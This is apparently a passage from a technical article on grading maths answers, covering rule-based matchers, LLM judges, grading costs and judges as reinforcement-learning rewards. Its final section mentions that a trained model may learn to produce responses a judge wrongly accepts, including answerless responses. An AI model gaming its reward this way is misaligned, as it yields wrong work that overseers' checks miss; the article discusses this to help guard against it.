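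The pipeline in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, from October 2026, instead chooses the grader by the type of reference answer, and calls GPT-5.6 Luna only when that answer is free-form. This keeps the number of calls very low, but GPT-5.6 Luna never rechecks a correct formula that the matcher fails to recognise.

The rules accepted 2,119 of o1-mini's 4,428 answers on Omni-MATH. Sending only the other 2,309 to GPT-4o would have reduced the number it had to grade by 48%. GPT-4o accepted 545 of those, so the final score would have been 60.2%, compared with 58.7% when it graded everything. The extra 1.5 points come from the 66 answers that the rules accepted and GPT-4o rejected. In 30 of these, the rules had only matched two empty strings. A matcher that runs first therefore has to be able to abstain, because no later stage checks the answers it accepts.

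How much the rules help a weak judge depends on which correct answers the judge rejects. Suppose the rules accept 79% of correct answers, as they did for o1-mini, and the judge alone accepts 88%. If the judge's false rejections are spread evenly across correct answers, the combination accepts 79% + 21% × 0.88, or 97.5%. But if the judge accepts only half of the correct answers that the rules miss, the total is 89.5%, only 1.5 points higher than the judge alone. False acceptances barely change in either case, because nearly all the wrong answers still reach the judge.

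AutoVerifier extends the idea by building its rules from a judge's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues ran a verifier on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped its recurring errors. GPT-5.5 then wrote a "rule card" for each group, specifying when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain. If a program could carry out the comparison, GPT-5.5 wrote the code. Otherwise, the rule went into the judge's prompt.

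One rule handles missing units. For example, if a question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference is 6.79 Nm, the rule accepts a response of 6.79 because the question specifies the unit and the response has only one final number. The rule abstains if the response has several final numbers or an unsupported unit.

A new rule had to get its supporting examples right, avoid errors on similar-looking counterexamples, cover something that existing rules didn't, and cause no new errors on the 5,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues later tested 200 candidate rules with some of these checks removed. When they skipped the full rerun of the examples, the process accepted rules that made 17 errors. A small set of simple, generic rules written without this process also did badly. They settled 502 test cases but got 15 wrong that the model alone had got right.

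On the four tests, AutoVerifier's rules settled 2,665 of the 8,295 cases, which reduced calls to GPT-5.4-Mini by 32.13%. All 2,665 verdicts matched the labels, including 149 that GPT-5.4-Mini would have got wrong. Average accuracy rose from 91.03% with the ordinary prompt to 91.29% with the improved prompt and 93.05% with the rules. The same rules raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 89.31% to 91.62%, so the gain isn't specific to GPT-5.4-Mini.

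Human graders are most useful where two different judges disagree. For GPT-5's answers on Omni-MATH-2, this would have meant reading 338 answers instead of 4,181. The human graders' decisions can then become new test cases for the rules.

### What grading costs

Commercial grading became much cheaper in 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Since 30 July, the model has cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

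Grading 15 models on Omni-MATH takes 66,420 verdicts. The real responses and rewritten answers in SCI-VerifyBench average about 3,000 tokens, so it is reasonable to assume 3,500 input tokens per verdict, including the problem, reference and instructions. GPT-4o and similar judges wrote about 200 tokens per verdict in Feng and colleagues' tests. One Luna verdict therefore costs $0.00094 (3,500 × $0.20/1,000,000 + 200 × $1.20/1,000,000).

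| Way of grading 66,420 responses | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna on everything | $62 |
| Luna on everything, with 1,000 output tokens per verdict | $126 |
| Luna after rules that settle 32% | $42 |
| Hosted 1.5-billion-parameter judge | $10 |

The last row uses the hosting prices listed in Featherless' *TIGER-Lab/general-verifier*, $0.04 for input and $0.08 for output, assuming these are also per million tokens. The small judge costs about a sixth as much as Luna, but this saves only $52 on the entire evaluation.

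Running a judge locally could be cheaper still. xVerify 8B took 62 seconds to grade 200 maths responses, and at that speed the job would take 5.7 hours. It would cost less than Luna's $62 if the hardware costs less than about $11 an hour, not counting the time to set up the judge and check that it works.

Luna may be less accurate than GPT-5.4-Mini, though. OpenAI describes it in *GPT-5.6 Luna* as roughly equivalent to the earlier "nano" models, a smaller class than "mini", and Zhao and colleagues didn't test it. A team should first try Luna on a few hundred labelled answers.

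Accuracy is a better reason to build learned rules than saving money on model calls. The recorded sessions for the AutoVerifier project used 6.97 billion tokens, which would cost about $5,100 at GPT-5.5's prices. If the rules avoid 32% of Luna calls, they save about $0.0003 per response, so it would take around 17 million responses to recover that cost.

### When a distilled judge is still worth using

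The best argument for a distilled judge is that its weights are fixed, so scores stay comparable even if a commercial provider withdraws its models. Local grading also keeps unpublished problems and reference answers off another company's servers.

But any model with downloadable weights has these advantages, whether or not it learned from GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B, using AutoVerifier's prompt, averaged 89.31% on the four tests, almost the same as CompassVerifier-32B's 89.37%, with an eighth as many parameters. A general open model is also easier to replace when a better one appears, because nobody has to collect labels and train the new one to grade.

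The main advantage of a trained judge is speed. CompassVerifier can give its verdict in one token, while Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 1,157 tokens in Feng and colleagues' tests and over 2,000 on VerifierBench in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The difference hardly matters for a few thousand responses, but it can determine whether grading millions is affordable. Trained judges also seem to depend less on the exact prompt.

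A judge that gives repeatable verdicts can still make the same mistake every time. As well as using its local judge, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* regraded the responses from outside the training domain with two judges of different sizes from other model families. This is a sensible precaution for anyone publishing scores from a single small judge.

For a new benchmark of a few thousand maths problems, the best default is probably a strict matcher followed by a current commercial model or a good open one. CoSineVerifier is worth testing if many answers need calculation or unit conversion and the team can run its code safely. Omni-Judge is mainly useful for reproducing older Omni-MATH scores, because it makes too many errors when grading newer models and a much more accurate judge costs very little per answer.

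### Verdicts as training rewards

Judges also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several responses to a problem, a judge grades them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Grading errors therefore affect the model itself and not just a benchmark result, because the model may learn to produce more responses of the kind the judge wrongly accepts.

The method used for SCI-Verifier compares each reward with the average for its group, so one wrong verdict can have a large effect. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all are wrong. With correct grading, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect on training. If the judge wrongly accepts one attempt, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. That attempt gets a training signal of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training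 then reinforces a wrong answer, and the group contains no correct attempt to counteract it.

If a judge accepts 7% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight wrong attempts is 1 − 0.93⁸, or 44%. At a 1% error rate, the chance is still 8%. Many training methods discard groups in which every attempt received the same reward. A false acceptance stops an all-wrong group from being discarded, and that group can then take the place of a useful one. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, between 37% and 98% of groups had uniform rewards, depending on model size, and in the 98% case every attempt in those groups had failed. For a model that weak, false acceptances could easily outnumber real successes. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* used a rule-based grader for maths training, which reduces this danger.

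False rejections also hurt training because they remove correct answers the model could have learned from. Liu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with different graders and measured its accuracy on three sets of competition maths problems, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Grader supplying the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
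| Math-Verify | 63.1% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 19.6% | 15.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 82.2% | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 83.3% | 21.2% | 17.2% |

Every language-model grader did far better than the rules. CompassVerifier-32B was 27 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench, but using it as the grader in training led to an advantage of only about two points. Most of the answers it graded in training were probably much easier to compare than those in VerifierBench. Feng and colleagues also found that model-based graders produced better results than rules, and that CoSineVerifier worked best, with gains of 1.7 to 6.6 points on AIME 2024.

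Selecting the best of many responses carries a similar risk, even without training. Hariri, Chen and colleagues note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) that an incomplete verifier can let through more false positives as the number of candidates grows, so they treat the judge as part of the system under evaluation.

Some judges can be led to accept responses that contain no answer, so it is useful to check separately that an answer is present. Liu and colleagues keep the "invalid" verdict partly because a model could exploit such responses during training. Removing AutoVerifier's rules for invalid or conflicting outputs and sending those cases back to GPT-5.4-Mini lowered average accuracy by 0.43 points, more than removing any other group of rules. A different grader should score the finished model, since the one that supplied the rewards will probably miss errors the model learned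 from them.
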